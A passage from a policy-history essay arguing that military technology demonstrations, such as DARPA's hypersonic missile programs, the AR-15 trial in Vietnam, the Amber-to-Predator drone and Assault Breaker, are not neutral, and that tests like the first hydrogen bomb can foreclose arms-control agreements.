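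Steven Walker told reporters in March 2018 how DARPA had pressed for more work of this kind (Defense Writers Group, 2018). In spring 2017 DARPA took a comparison of American and foreign progress to Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, and "really tried to convince the department" to start a national initiative. It pushed for the initiative again in that autumn's budget negotiations. DARPA did not get everything it asked for, but it got more money for flight tests, and some of the services got more money as well. Walker said "we did help the Air Force get a budget increase" for a follow-on to TBG that would build operational prototypes. DARPA used part of its own increase to start OpFires, a joint program to give the Army a ground-launched version.

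Walker had worked on hypersonics for about ten years and had once managed a program for a reusable hypersonic aircraft. When a reporter asked about reviving it, he said DARPA first wanted to see how the engine performed, and then, "if I have anything to do with it, we will have a program."

Two weeks after that meeting, Walker told a House subcommittee that DARPA and the Air Force were setting up a transition effort like the one for the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (*A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request*, 2018). For that missile, DARPA had housed a joint deployment office at its own headquarters. Walker also testified that the agency's new leaders were "actively meeting with and strengthening relationships with senior military leadership".

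The neutrality claim assumes that an agency demonstrates a system and a service then decides what to do about it. With TBG, much of this happened in the opposite order. Aviation Week's *U.S. Hypersonic Programs Hit First Bumps On Path To Weaponization* reports that the Air Force approved the development of ARRW in March 2017 and by June 2019 was carrying a test version under an aircraft, without releasing it. Neither TBG nor HAWC had flown by then. DARPA had planned to fly TBG in 2019 but still had not done so when Aviation Week reported on the delays in 2020. DARPA later flew TBG in secret. Trimble's *Design Fix Required After DARPA Secretly Tested Hypersonic TBG* reports that the flight's purpose was to reduce the risks for ARRW, the follow-on program.

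Walker had a sensible reason for starting early. He told the Defense Writers Group (2019) that DARPA had worked with the Air Force and the Pentagon's leaders on the follow-on so that the service could accept the concepts if they succeeded in flight. A service that waits for a successful test before it requests money may lose two years and the team that built the system. But planning ahead also creates contracts, offices and careers before the test that ought to inform the decision. With ARRW already under way, a failed test became a design problem to fix within ARRW rather than a reason not to start a program.

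The Air Force wanted a hypersonic weapon before DARPA demonstrated one. Aviation Week attributes the Air Force's decision to Russian and Chinese flight tests between 2014 and 2016, which put both countries clearly ahead. DARPA's lobbying therefore probably affected the size and timing of the American effort more than whether there would be one. But DARPA also helped create the demand. Work and other Pentagon leaders heard about the foreign lead from DARPA, which already had two programs to promote as a way to catch up.

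### What became of the two missiles

HAWC's flight tests went better than those of TBG's successor. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin each built a version, and Raytheon's made the first free flight in September 2021. In DARPA's announcement (2021), the program manager, Andrew Knoedler, said the flight "brings us one step closer to transitioning HAWC to a program of record". The following July, after another Raytheon flight of more than 300 nautical miles, DARPA (2022) quoted him as saying that "DARPA demonstrations are always about learning". Both statements can be true, but a manager who wants a program of record hopes the demonstrations will support one.

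Lockheed Martin's version of HAWC made the program's last flight in January 2023. Knoedler then said that HAWC had "created a generation of new hypersonic engineers and scientists" (DARPA, 2023). He meant this as praise, and a country that wants hypersonic weapons needs these people. They also make the next program easier to start, and their employers need to find them other work if there isn't one.

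The Air Force gave Raytheon a $985 million contract for HACM in 2022, before HAWC's last flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hypersonic Scramjet Missile HAWC Successfully Tested for Last Time* describes HACM as a follow-on to HAWC's technology. It also quotes General Duke Richardson, whose command manages Air Force development, as saying "there's value in completing" the HAWC tests anyway.

HACM then ran into problems too. The Air Force is developing it through a rapid purchasing route intended to take five years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). DefenseScoop's *GAO*, an account of the same assessment, reports that design delays had already forced the program to cut its planned flight tests from seven to five. The Air Force still asked for $404 million to begin buying the missile in fiscal year 2027, and auditors warned that purchases would start before the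 tests had demonstrated everything HACM is supposed to do. In October 2026, *First Release Of USAF's New HACM Hypersonic Cruise Missile Has Happened* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported the missile's first release from an aircraft, over an Australian test range.

ARRW has a stranger history. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) describes its early tests and budgets. Harper's *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program with $694M contract* (2026) and Trevithick's *Ship-Killing ARRW Hypersonic Missile Variant Struggling To Get Full Support From Lawmakers* (2026) cover later developments.

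| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Air Force cancels a competing glide missile to save money and keeps ARRW |
| 2021 | Three flight tests fail in a row |
| 2022 | Three flight tests succeed, and in December the complete missile flies for the first time |
| March 2023 | A complete missile fails, and the Air Force secretary declares more commitment to HACM |
| March 2024 | The Air Force holds a final test and declines to discuss the result |
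| Fiscal year 2025 budget | The Air Force requests no money for ARRW |
| Fiscal year 2026 budget | The Air Force requests $387.1 million to buy it |
| September 2026 | Lockheed Martin receives a $694 million production contract |
| November 2026 | Senate appropriators propose cutting about 75 percent from the request for a ship-killing version |

In 2023 the Air Force came close to rejecting the ARRW outright. The missile had a poor test record, and the Air Force preferred a rival, the HACM, partly because a B-52 bomber could carry perhaps 20 HACMs but only four ARRWs. DARPA remained interested and requested $82 million for TBG for fiscal year 2024, more than double the previous year's amount, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Scraps Purchase of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Vehicle*.

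Then HACM fell behind schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-183 Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW)* says the Air Force started buying ARRW after all because of those delays. Carlton Haelig, a defense analyst, told Harper that testing had evidently persuaded the service that it had a workable missile. Neither explanation requires lobbying. The Air Force had a tested design and a company able to build it, so when its first choice was late, it could buy its second instead of waiting.

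Outside advocates welcomed the contract. Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official at the Mitchell Institute, which argues for American air power, told Harper that in hypersonics "China has stolen a march on the United States". Lockheed Martin gained a production line, and the Air Force gained a weapon that its chief of staff said could threaten targets anywhere in the world.

The decision to buy is less deliberate than this history makes it seem. As late as August 2025, the Congressional Research Service found that the Pentagon had no program of record for any hypersonic weapon, which it said suggested that officials might not have approved either a defined mission or long-term funding. Mike White, formerly the Pentagon's principal director for hypersonics, had said that the department had not decided to acquire the weapons and was building prototypes to help evaluate them. Yet the Air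 Force had already asked Congress for money to buy ARRW. Critics have long argued that these weapons lack a defined mission and add little to deterrence, and this dispute was still unresolved when the purchases began.

### The AR-15 in Vietnam

ARPA's trial of the AR-15 rifle in Vietnam is an example of a demonstration that strengthened an existing constituency. ArmaLite, a small American company, designed the rifle without ARPA's involvement in the late 1950s, after an Army general asked for a lightweight rifle. The Army tested it but stayed with the M14, a heavier rifle developed by its own ordnance experts. Colt bought the rights to the AR-15 in 1959 and needed customers. Air Force general Curtis LeMay tried the rifle in 1960 and wanted it for air base guards.

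In 1962 Project AGILE, ARPA's research program on fighting insurgencies, supplied about 1,000 AR-15s to South Vietnamese units and their American advisers. The aim was to learn whether the rifle suited Vietnamese soldiers, who were generally smaller than Americans and struggled with the heavy American rifles of the Second World War. ARPA's field unit collected reports from combat and ran a separate comparison with the M2 carbine, a light weapon from the 1940s. In an enthusiastic report that August, the unit recommended the AR-15 as the basic weapon for Vietnamese troops and included graphic accounts of the wounds the rifle caused.

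The report was weak evidence for arming American troops with the AR-15. The combat accounts came from soldiers and advisers who had just received a new weapon they liked, and nobody had given similar units M14s for comparison. The report described few casualties, and Army laboratory tests later failed to reproduce the most extreme wounds. It could reasonably support the conclusion that the AR-15 was better than an old carbine for the soldiers who tried it, which was roughly what ARPA had set out to learn.

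But people in Washington soon used the trial in an argument about which rifle American soldiers should carry. Civilian analysts on Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's staff compared the AR-15 with the M14 that September and strongly favored the AR-15. McNamara ordered the Army to run its own comparison. The Army's testers preferred the M14, and the Army's inspector general then found that some of them had biased the tests in the M14's favor. In 1963 McNamara ended purchases of the M14. Late that year the Pentagon ordered 85,000 AR-15s for the Army and 19,000 for the Air Force, under the military name M16.

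The Army regarded this as a one-time purchase to fill a gap until a more advanced weapon was ready, but that weapon never worked well enough to adopt. As the war grew, American commanders in Vietnam asked for many more M16s, and in 1967 the Army made a version of it the standard rifle. DARPA's 1997 survey lists the M16 among the agency's transitions to the Army.

Colt gained the most from this. The Army had the clearest right to refuse the rifle and did so for years, until Defense Secretary McNamara overruled it. Because McNamara still had the authority to decide, the outcome was closer to a series of limited choices, each of which made the next one easier, than to foreclosure in the sense of a choice nobody could make. Once the M14 was out of production and its intended replacement had failed, the M16 was almost the only option left.

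LeMay wanted the rifle and Colt was selling it before ARPA's trial began. The trial added combat experience, which the rifle's supporters could not have got from a firing range. Given the analysts' other evidence and his impatience with the Army's ordnance experts, McNamara might have forced the change without the trial, though it would probably have taken longer.

The advocates may also have been right that the Army needed a lighter rifle, but their victory still led to harm. The Army changed the gunpowder in the M16's ammunition without properly correcting the effects on the rifle, and it sent many soldiers to Vietnam with too little cleaning equipment and training. Rifles jammed in combat, and a House subcommittee that investigated in 1967 severely criticized the Army's management. A trial of 1,000 rifles with the original ammunition could have revealed few of these problems.

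### From Amber to an armed Predator

The Predator drone came from a DARPA project that the military services declined. In 1984 DARPA began funding Amber, a small unmanned aircraft designed by the engineer Abraham Karem. Most drones of the time could stay up for only a few hours and crashed often. Amber first flew in 1986, and in 1988 one stayed in the air for more than 38 hours. By then Congress, annoyed by the services' overlapping drone programs, had merged their budgets under a single office. No service would champion Amber, and the program ended in 1990.

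Karem's company failed the same year. Amber could easily have disappeared, as other technologies do when the team breaks up after a demonstration, but the defense company General Atomics bought the business and kept Karem and several of the engineers. They had already designed a simpler aircraft for export, the Gnat 750. When war broke out in Bosnia, the CIA wanted to watch troops and artillery there for long periods, and it flew Gnats over the country in 1994.

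The Pentagon wanted something similar with a satellite link, so that operators could control it from farther away. In January 1994 it hired General Atomics to build the Predator as one of the first Advanced Concept Technology Demonstrations, in which troops try out prototypes. The Predator flew that summer, and a year later, with the demonstration still under way, it was flying missions over Bosnia. Commanders who had watched its live video did not want to give it up, and their support helped the program more than another test result would have.

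The Predator's other supporters had various reasons. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted the Air Force rather than the Army to run a promising new aircraft, and set up a Predator squadron in 1995. General Atomics wanted orders. Representative Jerry Lewis of California, where the company was based, sat on the committee that controlled defense spending. He pushed to place the program under an Air Force office known for changing aircraft quickly, which mattered later when the Air Force wanted to make a quick change to the Predator.

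At this point the Predator had been approved only as a surveillance aircraft. It became a weapon in several steps. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Predator crews could see targets but had trouble directing pilots to them. General John Jumper, who commanded the Air Force in Europe, had a few Predators fitted with lasers that could mark a target for another aircraft's bomb. After the war the Air Force removed the lasers because they were not part of the official program. Jumper, who had moved to the command responsible for combat aircraft, had them put back. In 2000 he decided that the Predator should carry its own missiles.

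Government lawyers first had to consider whether an armed Predator would count as a cruise missile banned by a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union, and they concluded that it would not. Meanwhile, the CIA was flying unarmed Predators over Afghanistan. In September 2000 one filmed a tall man in white whom analysts believed to be Osama bin Laden, but the United States had no weapon close enough to use. This gave the White House's counterterrorism staff a strong reason to want the armed version. In February 2001 a Predator in Nevada hit a tank with a Hellfire missile.

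The successful test of the armed Predator left open whether to use it. On 4 September 2001, senior officials still disagreed over who would pay for the armed flights and who would give the order to fire. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, doubted whether the agency should operate such a weapon. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington a week later, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by 7 October.

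The attacks explain the speed of that decision better than any advocate's efforts do. But only a country that already had an armed drone could have sent one within a month. If the missile had still been a proposal, officials would have had more time to argue over Tenet's question, and the habits of the first months might have been less settled when they answered it.

Amber's designers had also planned a version with a warhead, so DARPA's original project was not wholly peaceful. But DARPA had not planned what followed, since the services had turned Amber down and the agency had moved on. Demand for long-range surveillance came from Bosnia, several years after the demonstration. Demand for an armed aircraft came later still, largely because of what crews had seen while using the surveillance aircraft. Somebody could have refused at each stage, but the question had become narrower. In 2000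 Jumper could ask whether an aircraft that the Air Force already owned should carry a missile that the Army already used, without anyone needing to ask whether the United States should develop a remote-controlled aircraft for killing individuals.

### Advocacy that loses

Defenders of DARPA can fairly reply that none of this is improper. Somebody has to explain a new system to officials who have never seen one, and the people who built it usually understand it best. Walker described the effort to persuade Work as part of DARPA's role of telling the truth to national leaders. If the agency believed that the United States was falling dangerously behind, keeping quiet would not have respected the Pentagon's freedom to choose. In the rifle case, the inspector general's findings suggest that biased advocacy inside the Army led to its refusal.

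Advocates also often lose. OpFires made its first successful flight in July 2022 and ended in the same fiscal year. The Navy spent several years on HALO, a hypersonic missile for attacking ships. According to Zona Militar, it had chosen Raytheon and Lockheed Martin for the early work, and both had been heavily involved in HAWC, a successful DARPA demonstration. Although these are two of the largest defense companies in the world, the Navy canceled the next phase in autumn 2024. *U.S. Navy Cancels Critical HALO Hypersonic Missile Citing Cost Concerns*, in Naval News, cites a spokesperson's explanation that the Navy could not deliver the missile on schedule within its budget.

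Some skeptics are organized too. Two months after HAWC's last flight, Bugos (2023), in *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons*, reported sharp criticism of the Pentagon's hypersonic effort from budget analysts working for the Pentagon and for Congress. The senators who proposed in November 2026 to cut the ship-killing ARRW called the request "early to need" and, according to Trevithick, gave no further explanation.

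These losses are good evidence that a constituency cannot force a service to deploy a system, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference. Even honest advocacy can change the chance of deployment. A demonstration program spends public money on making some people expert in a weapon and giving them a reason to want it, but does not pay anyone to become equally expert in the case against it. The skeptics at the Congressional Research Service and the budget offices have many other programs to examine, and most of their objections concern cost, schedule and purpose. People who object to a weapon because of what it might do in the world have no comparable office in the Pentagon.

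A refusal is also easier to reverse than a purchase, at least while the people and designs are still available. The services turned down Amber and the Air Force gave up on ARRW, but both programs returned when circumstances changed. The Navy's decision on HALO may not be final either. *The US Navy quest for an air-launched hypersonic weapon is still ongoing* (Molinelli, 2026) reports that several companies are still developing hypersonic missiles for Navy aircraft, some without a Pentagon contract.

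## Doctrine written around a demonstrated capability

Advocates have to argue for a system again in every budget. Their case is easier once official military doctrine calls for what the system does, because rejecting the system then leaves the military without a way to carry out part of that doctrine.

Blythe (2010) explains in *AirLand Battle* that an army uses doctrine to prepare for the battles it thinks most likely and to steer its commanders toward the same actions. Suppose a general staff decides to stop an enemy's reserves with a missile that has so far hit only a few test targets. Planners give missile units that job and assign fewer aircraft to it. Officers train expecting to have the missile, and the budget office cancels an older weapon to help pay for it. If the missile turns out badly, the government can still refuse it, but it must then bring back the older weapon, write a new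 plan, or accept that nothing will stop the reserves.

A demonstration can be responsible for doctrine only if it comes before the doctrine or at least influences the people writing it. Defense writers usually cite the example of Assault Breaker, DARPA's demonstration of a way to attack tanks far behind the front.

### The second wave

In the 1970s NATO expected the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to attack Western Europe in successive waves of armor. A NATO battalion at the front might face as many as 120 tanks within half an hour, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, and later waves would advance through any gap the first opened. NATO had relied on small nuclear weapons to counter such an attack. But the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States, and European governments were unlikely to approve a nuclear war on their own territory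 in time. Matching the Pact's numbers was also politically impractical.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the Pentagon, told the story of DARPA's response in a two-volume study commissioned by the agency. In the overview, Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues (2003), in *Transformation and Transition*, trace the idea to studies in the early and mid-1970s, some of which DARPA helped pay for. These suggested that conventional weapons could do the job if they were accurate enough. Robert Moore, who worked in DARPA's tactical technology office, combined several proposals into one system:

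1. A radar aircraft finds moving vehicles deep in enemy territory.
2. A center on the ground combines the radar data with other intelligence and picks targets.
3. A missile flies toward them, and the radar corrects its course on the way because the tanks have moved.
4. Above the tanks, the missile releases submunitions, small weapons that each find and attack a vehicle on their own.

*Transformation and Transition*, the companion volume of case studies (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), reports that the idea failed to win funding at first. Some people at DARPA objected that it mostly combined technology that already existed or soon would. In 1976 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, backed the idea and pointed out that nobody had tried to put the pieces together. Robert Fossum, DARPA's new director, approved Assault Breaker in 1978, despite worrying that a system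 with so many links would prove "fragile" in combat.

DARPA's directors came close to making the neutrality claim when they described the program to Congress. Fossum's predecessor, George Heilmeier, testified in 1976 that the agency must be able to explore a concept without committing anyone to full development, even if the concept worked. Fossum said any purchase would be up to the services, but he also described a steering group whose main purpose was to plan the transition and produce the formal statement of need that a purchase requires. The group included representatives of the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, which writes Army doctrine. They were therefore helping to establish a need for the system before anyone knew whether it worked.

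### Five hits on parked tanks

DARPA began with the components and then tested them in increasingly complex combinations, with competing contractors for the radar, the missile and the submunition. General Dynamics built a submunition that steered itself into a tank. Avco's rival submunition, the Skeet, scanned the ground with a heat sensor and fired a slug of metal at a tank from above. DARPA dropped a third type, guided by very short radio waves, after it failed in free-fall tests in 1980. Both competing missiles proved accurate enough.

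The Pentagon had told Congress that the last shots would test the whole system against moving tanks, but the final tests, at White Sands in New Mexico in late 1982, used parked ones. After several failures, five General Dynamics submunitions each hit a different tank in the last test, but the Skeets hit nothing.

Accounts of this success differ on some basic points. The IDA overview says that an airborne radar guided the missile, but the more detailed case study says that a ground radar was used in place of the aircraft. War on the Rocks dates the successful demonstration to late 1981 and puts the tanks ninety miles away. The case study is probably the best guide because it follows the tests phase by phase, but it is unclear about how much the submunition trials relied on drops from aircraft instead of missiles.

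According to the case study, DARPA had shown that a submunition could pick out a tank and hit it, and that a missile could get close enough to release one. It had not shown that the full chain worked against moving tanks, let alone against an enemy using jamming and decoys. Two related DARPA projects, for locating enemy transmitters and for merging intelligence reports, ran late and were never included in the tests. While the program was still under way, General Donald Keith, who ran Army research and development, told Congress that the sensor and warhead were not yet small enough to fit together inside a missile. Van Atta and colleagues conclude that the results satisfied technologists but were less persuasive to officers who might soon have to fight.

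### Which came first

In August 1982, the Army published AirLand Battle, a doctrine that called for attacking an enemy's rear echelons while fighting the first. NATO adopted a related plan, Follow-On Forces Attack, two years later.

| Year | Doctrine | Assault Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The Army publishes Active Defense, its previous doctrine | The Defense Science Board recommends a demonstration |
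| 1977–1978 | General Donn Starry develops the ideas behind AirLand Battle | DARPA approves the program in 1978 |
| 1982 | The Army publishes AirLand Battle in August | Five submunitions hit five tanks in December |
| 1984 | NATO adopts Follow-On Forces Attack in November | The Army and Air Force agree in May on who will build what |
| 1985–1986 | The Army revises AirLand Battle in 1986 | Full-scale development of the radar aircraft and the Army's missile begins |

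AirLand Battle was in print four months before the five hits. If War on the Rocks has the right date, the demonstration came first by less than a year, but the thinking behind the doctrine was still much older. Starry, who ran the Training and Doctrine Command from 1977, recalled returning that May to the battlefields of Israel's 1973 war and applying what had happened there to Europe. This led Starry to the idea of extending the battle in time and distance, which "resulted in requirements for long-range surveillance" and for weapons to match. In this account, the doctrine created the demand for the technology. The dates support Starry, though a general looking back on a famous doctrine might well describe it that way regardless.

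Blythe explains AirLand Battle largely as a reaction to the faults of Active Defense. The Army had rejected that doctrine, partly because a few generals wrote much of it themselves instead of leaving it to the Army's schools. A long argument followed in the journal *Military Review*, and civilian critics joined in. The new doctrine also drew on Soviet military theory. Blythe thinks weapons shaped the Army's doctrine too, including weapons that were not yet in service. But these were the Abrams tank, the Bradley fighting vehicle, two helicopters and the Patriot air defense missile, all of which the Army was already developing for itself.

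IDA's researchers heard conflicting opinions about DARPA's part in this. A slide in Van Atta (2003), in *Technology Convergence and Disruptive Technology*, quotes an unnamed person as saying that Assault Breaker had "no impact on AirLand Battle". The slide also gives the view that DARPA played a key role by running demonstrations that the services would not. The case study calls DARPA's exact role "a matter of some dispute" and suggests that its main contribution may have been to test the idea of striking deep and to maintain funding for the officers who supported it. Another chapter of the same volume gives DARPA more credit. It says Starry rewrote doctrine around the Army's five big weapons and newer technologies, many of which DARPA had instigated. DARPA commissioned the study, so its more generous judgments of the agency deserve some caution.

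"No impact" is probably right about the test results but too strong about the program. Early in the job, Starry heard briefings on accurate new weapons and concluded that they could stop Soviet tanks without nuclear warheads. Starry's command then took part in the steering group. Telling commanders to attack forces a hundred kilometers away would have made little sense if nobody expected to be able to find and hit them. Serious people thought the system feasible and were spending money on it, which was enough to support that expectation without the five hits.

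Follow-On Forces Attack is a better example of doctrine following a demonstration. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, proposed it, and the alliance adopted it almost two years after the last Assault Breaker test. It called for hitting Warsaw Pact forces while they were still one to three days from the front. According to War on the Rocks, Rogers drew on Assault Breaker, but also on AirLand Battle and on Air Force ideas about attacking supply routes and reserves. He might therefore have proposed something similar without the tests, though it would have been harder to convince the allies it was realistic.

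The plan NATO adopted in 1984 depended partly on equipment that did not yet exist. The Pentagon did not award the main development contract for the radar aircraft until September 1985. The planners listed the alliance's shortcomings, including that it had no suitable ground-launched missile and no way to target moving vehicles at night or through cloud. NATO had lacked these capabilities for years, but now an agreed plan depended on them, so anyone who wanted to cancel the missile or the radar would have to say how else to provide them.

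AirLand Battle developed alongside Assault Breaker, from ideas older than any of the combined tests, while Follow-On Forces Attack came after the demonstration and was partly influenced by it. In a later DARPA program, Assault Breaker II, the doctrine more clearly came first. *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations* (Doubleday, 2019) reports that the project was to provide the "technical underpinning" for a way of fighting that the military had already begun to adopt.

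### What the services built

Nobody fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system, even though two doctrines called for deep attack. The case studies follow its parts up to 2003.

| Part | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Airborne radar | Became JSTARS, a radar aircraft that the Air Force flies for both services |
| Ground-launched missile | Became the Army's ATACMS, at first with a warhead for targets softer than tanks |
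| Air-launched missile | The Air Force chose a stealthy cruise missile instead, which the Pentagon canceled after its price nearly tripled |
| General Dynamics submunition | The Army developed it further, then preferred another design, which it canceled in 2003 |
| Skeet submunition | The Air Force adopted it in a bomb dropped by aircraft |
| Course corrections from the radar aircraft to the missile | Still not in use |

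The Skeet entered service even though it missed in the test, while the submunition that hit all five tanks never did. The Skeet was cheaper, and the Air Force could drop it from aircraft it already had, so it did not have to fit inside an Army missile. These advantages evidently mattered more than the test results.

DARPA's history page *Assault Breaker* says the program laid the foundation for systems "fielded with high success". Van Atta and colleagues at IDA say the transition to a set of integrated technologies "largely failed". The assessments differ because DARPA is considering the individual systems, while IDA is considering whether they were combined, which was the purpose of the demonstration.

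The failure happened partly because doctrine committed the services to a task but left them free to argue about the equipment. NATO's plans for Follow-On Forces Attack eventually included nearly a hundred existing and planned systems, so the plans would still work without several of them. The Air Force could sincerely support deep attack while insisting on using cruise missiles and crewed aircraft.

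The services also declined to cut other forces to make room. IDA's interviews suggest that Assault Breaker threatened their existing programs, although War on the Rocks says it did not. If missiles could destroy tanks at long range, Congress might ask why the Army needed so many new tanks and the Air Force so many F-16s. One DARPA manager remembered a senior general replying to a 1978 briefing, "The Army doesn't like missiles". ATACMS survived partly because the Army fitted it to its existing forces, making it small enough for a rocket launcher it was already buying, so it did not have to create new units.

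JSTARS comes closer to the commitment that critics of the neutrality claim describe. The Pentagon canceled the Army's own project for a helicopter-borne radar and had both services rely on a single aircraft. In September 1996 it approved full production, although in trials the aircraft had struggled to reach its normal altitude, failed to reach the required one and broken down too often, according to the Pentagon's test office. By then the Army had no radar of its own to go back to. But commanders also wanted JSTARS because of its performance in the 1991 Gulf War, when two unfinished aircraft flew 49 missions. One of them found about 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to reinforce the attack on the town of Khafji. Aircraft then stopped the column, which was very nearly what Assault Breaker's designers had intended, except that they had planned to use missiles instead of piloted aircraft.

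The equipment also outlasted the doctrine. The Army abandoned AirLand Battle in 1993, after the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. The Air Force had wanted the Skeet bomb for use against tanks crowding through a few gaps into West Germany, but it kept the bomb and arranged for long-range bombers to carry it too. If doctrine alone had sustained these programs, they would have been easy to drop in the early 1990s, but by then they had contractors, budgets and, for JSTARS and ATACMS, a war record.

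### The Soviet reading

Soviet officers took this kind of weapon seriously well before the United States could use it. In a book dated March 1982, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, described an emerging "reconnaissance strike complex", a network that joins sensors directly to long-range weapons. That was nine months before the five hits, by IDA's dating, and almost nine years before JSTARS and ATACMS were first used in combat. Ogarkov could have learned of the American plans without spies, because DARPA ran Assault Breaker openly and Pentagon officials had been explaining it to Congress since the late 1970s.

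Van Atta and colleagues also report evidence that the Soviet military used training to experiment with ways to counter such strikes. According to War on the Rocks, Ogarkov recommended a "strategic pause" in Soviet weapons purchases after learning of the American advances, because Western modernization was canceling out the Soviet advantage in numbers. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Assault Breaker, since the United States was modernizing in many ways at once and Soviet planners had their own reasons to be interested in the same technology.

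If the Soviet General Staff believed in the system, the United States gained some of the deterrent value of deployment without deploying it. That gave American officials a new reason not to cancel the work publicly, since cancellation would have reassured Soviet planners, but no comparable reason to finish the system. The services went on building their separate pieces until the Soviet Union dissolved.

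## Tests that close off agreements: the hydrogen bomb and multiple warheads

Soviet planners reacted to Assault Breaker before the United States had a working system, but the two countries never seriously discussed banning it. A ban on some nuclear weapons was at least conceivable, and a test could ruin the chance of reaching one in ways that laboratory work usually does not.

While a weapon exists only in calculations, nobody can be sure it will work, and a rival may give up after a few failures. A successful test removes that doubt, even for a rival who learns nothing about the design.

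A test also makes the two sides unequal. Under a ban agreed before any test, each country gives up a weapon that neither has, but once one country has tested, it must give up a lead and the other must trust a country that already knows how to build the weapon. Suppose each country expects to be 50 units worse off if both end up with the weapon than if neither does. Before anyone tests, a ban is worth 50 to each. But a country that has just tested expects a few years as the only owner. If its leaders value those years at 60, they will go ahead with the weapon, because they still gain 60 − 50 = 10. The other country loses at least 50, so the two together would have done better with the ban.

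A ban also becomes harder to verify once a weapon has passed its tests. Other countries can often detect a nuclear explosion or a missile flight from outside the testing country, so a ban on tests may need no inspectors. A later ban has to cover production and deployment, which are easier to hide.

The hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile are two well-documented cases. The Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services developed them, not a research agency like DARPA, but a ban might have prevented each weapon's demonstration.

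### Truman's decision

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one, or even whether it was possible.

The argument over whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb began after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear weapons work, called for an effort as large, if necessary, as the wartime atomic bomb project. Teller also lobbied hard for developing the hydrogen bomb, though he had written in 1945 that scientists should have no special voice in how a weapon is used.

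At the end of October the AEC's scientific advisers met under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. All the members present hoped the country could avoid developing the new weapon, and the majority wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop it. In a separate report, two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed giving it up only if other countries pledged to do the same. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

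McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that no official studied this idea of a mutual ban on tests and nobody presented it to President Truman. The advisers kept their report secret, as instructed, and did not lobby for the ban, which Rabi later regretted. No one else lobbied for it either, while supporters of the bomb pressed their case on the Pentagon, Congress and the White House.

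Truman asked for advice from Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, who opposed the bomb. On 31 January 1950 they met him for seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build it. They nodded, and he said in that case the United States had no choice. Bundy thinks this was the right answer to the question as Truman heard it, which was whether to race or hold back alone.

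That same day, the three advisers had removed a paragraph from their recommendations that would have made something very like the neutrality claim policy. Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, reports that under Acheson's draft the AEC would find out whether the weapon was feasible, and the president could put off deciding whether to make any "beyond the number required for a test of feasibility". Johnson wanted no restriction on production, and the other two agreed to delete the paragraph.

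The deletion removed the point at which somebody would have had to stop and decide whether to make hydrogen bombs, though it did not order their production. Acheson had apparently never expected that pause to make much difference. According to Bundy, he recognized that the country would be likely to start making weapons promptly if a test succeeded.

### An attempt to postpone the first test

The work went badly for about a year, until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new design in early 1951 that used X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the design brought together scientists who had disagreed. Hans Bethe, for instance, had opposed the bomb but said he would work on it if the Soviet Union might get it first, and he now joined. Oppenheimer later told a security hearing that the design was "technically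 sweet", and that with such an idea "you argue about what to do about it only after" it has succeeded.

Yet in 1952 Oppenheimer tried to have the argument before the test. Acheson had set up a disarmament panel that spring, chaired by Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, then deputy director of the CIA. Bundy was its secretary, so his later account is partly that of a participant.

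At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) show that he offered this only as an illustration. The idea was attractive because the United States could find out whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, was doubtful because the United States had been insisting that any disarmament needed inspection, and a deal without inspection might persuade people that it was not essential.

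By September the panel had turned the suggestion into a written case for postponing the test, code-named Mike. It argued that success would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and make them work harder, and that they might learn something about the design from the fallout. The panel also thought the United States would be worse off if both sides had the bomb, because America and its allies had more targets suited to such a large explosion, and the Soviet Union could get more out of its small supply of bomb material by putting it into hydrogen bombs. Above all, the panel saw the test as a point of no return. It believed the American lead in atomic bombs was large enough to make waiting safe.

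Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, gave Acheson the main reply. He expected the Soviets to use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from a distance. He hoped that getting the hydrogen bomb first might frighten the Soviet Union into accepting disarmament.

The panel had almost no allies left in Washington. People who had opposed the bomb in 1949 had lost their positions or changed their minds, the country was at war in Korea, and military leaders wanted the weapon. In October Acheson and the new secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, quickly dismissed the proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. Bundy thinks Acheson was almost surely right to believe that technical success and political support had by then made the planned test impossible to stop.

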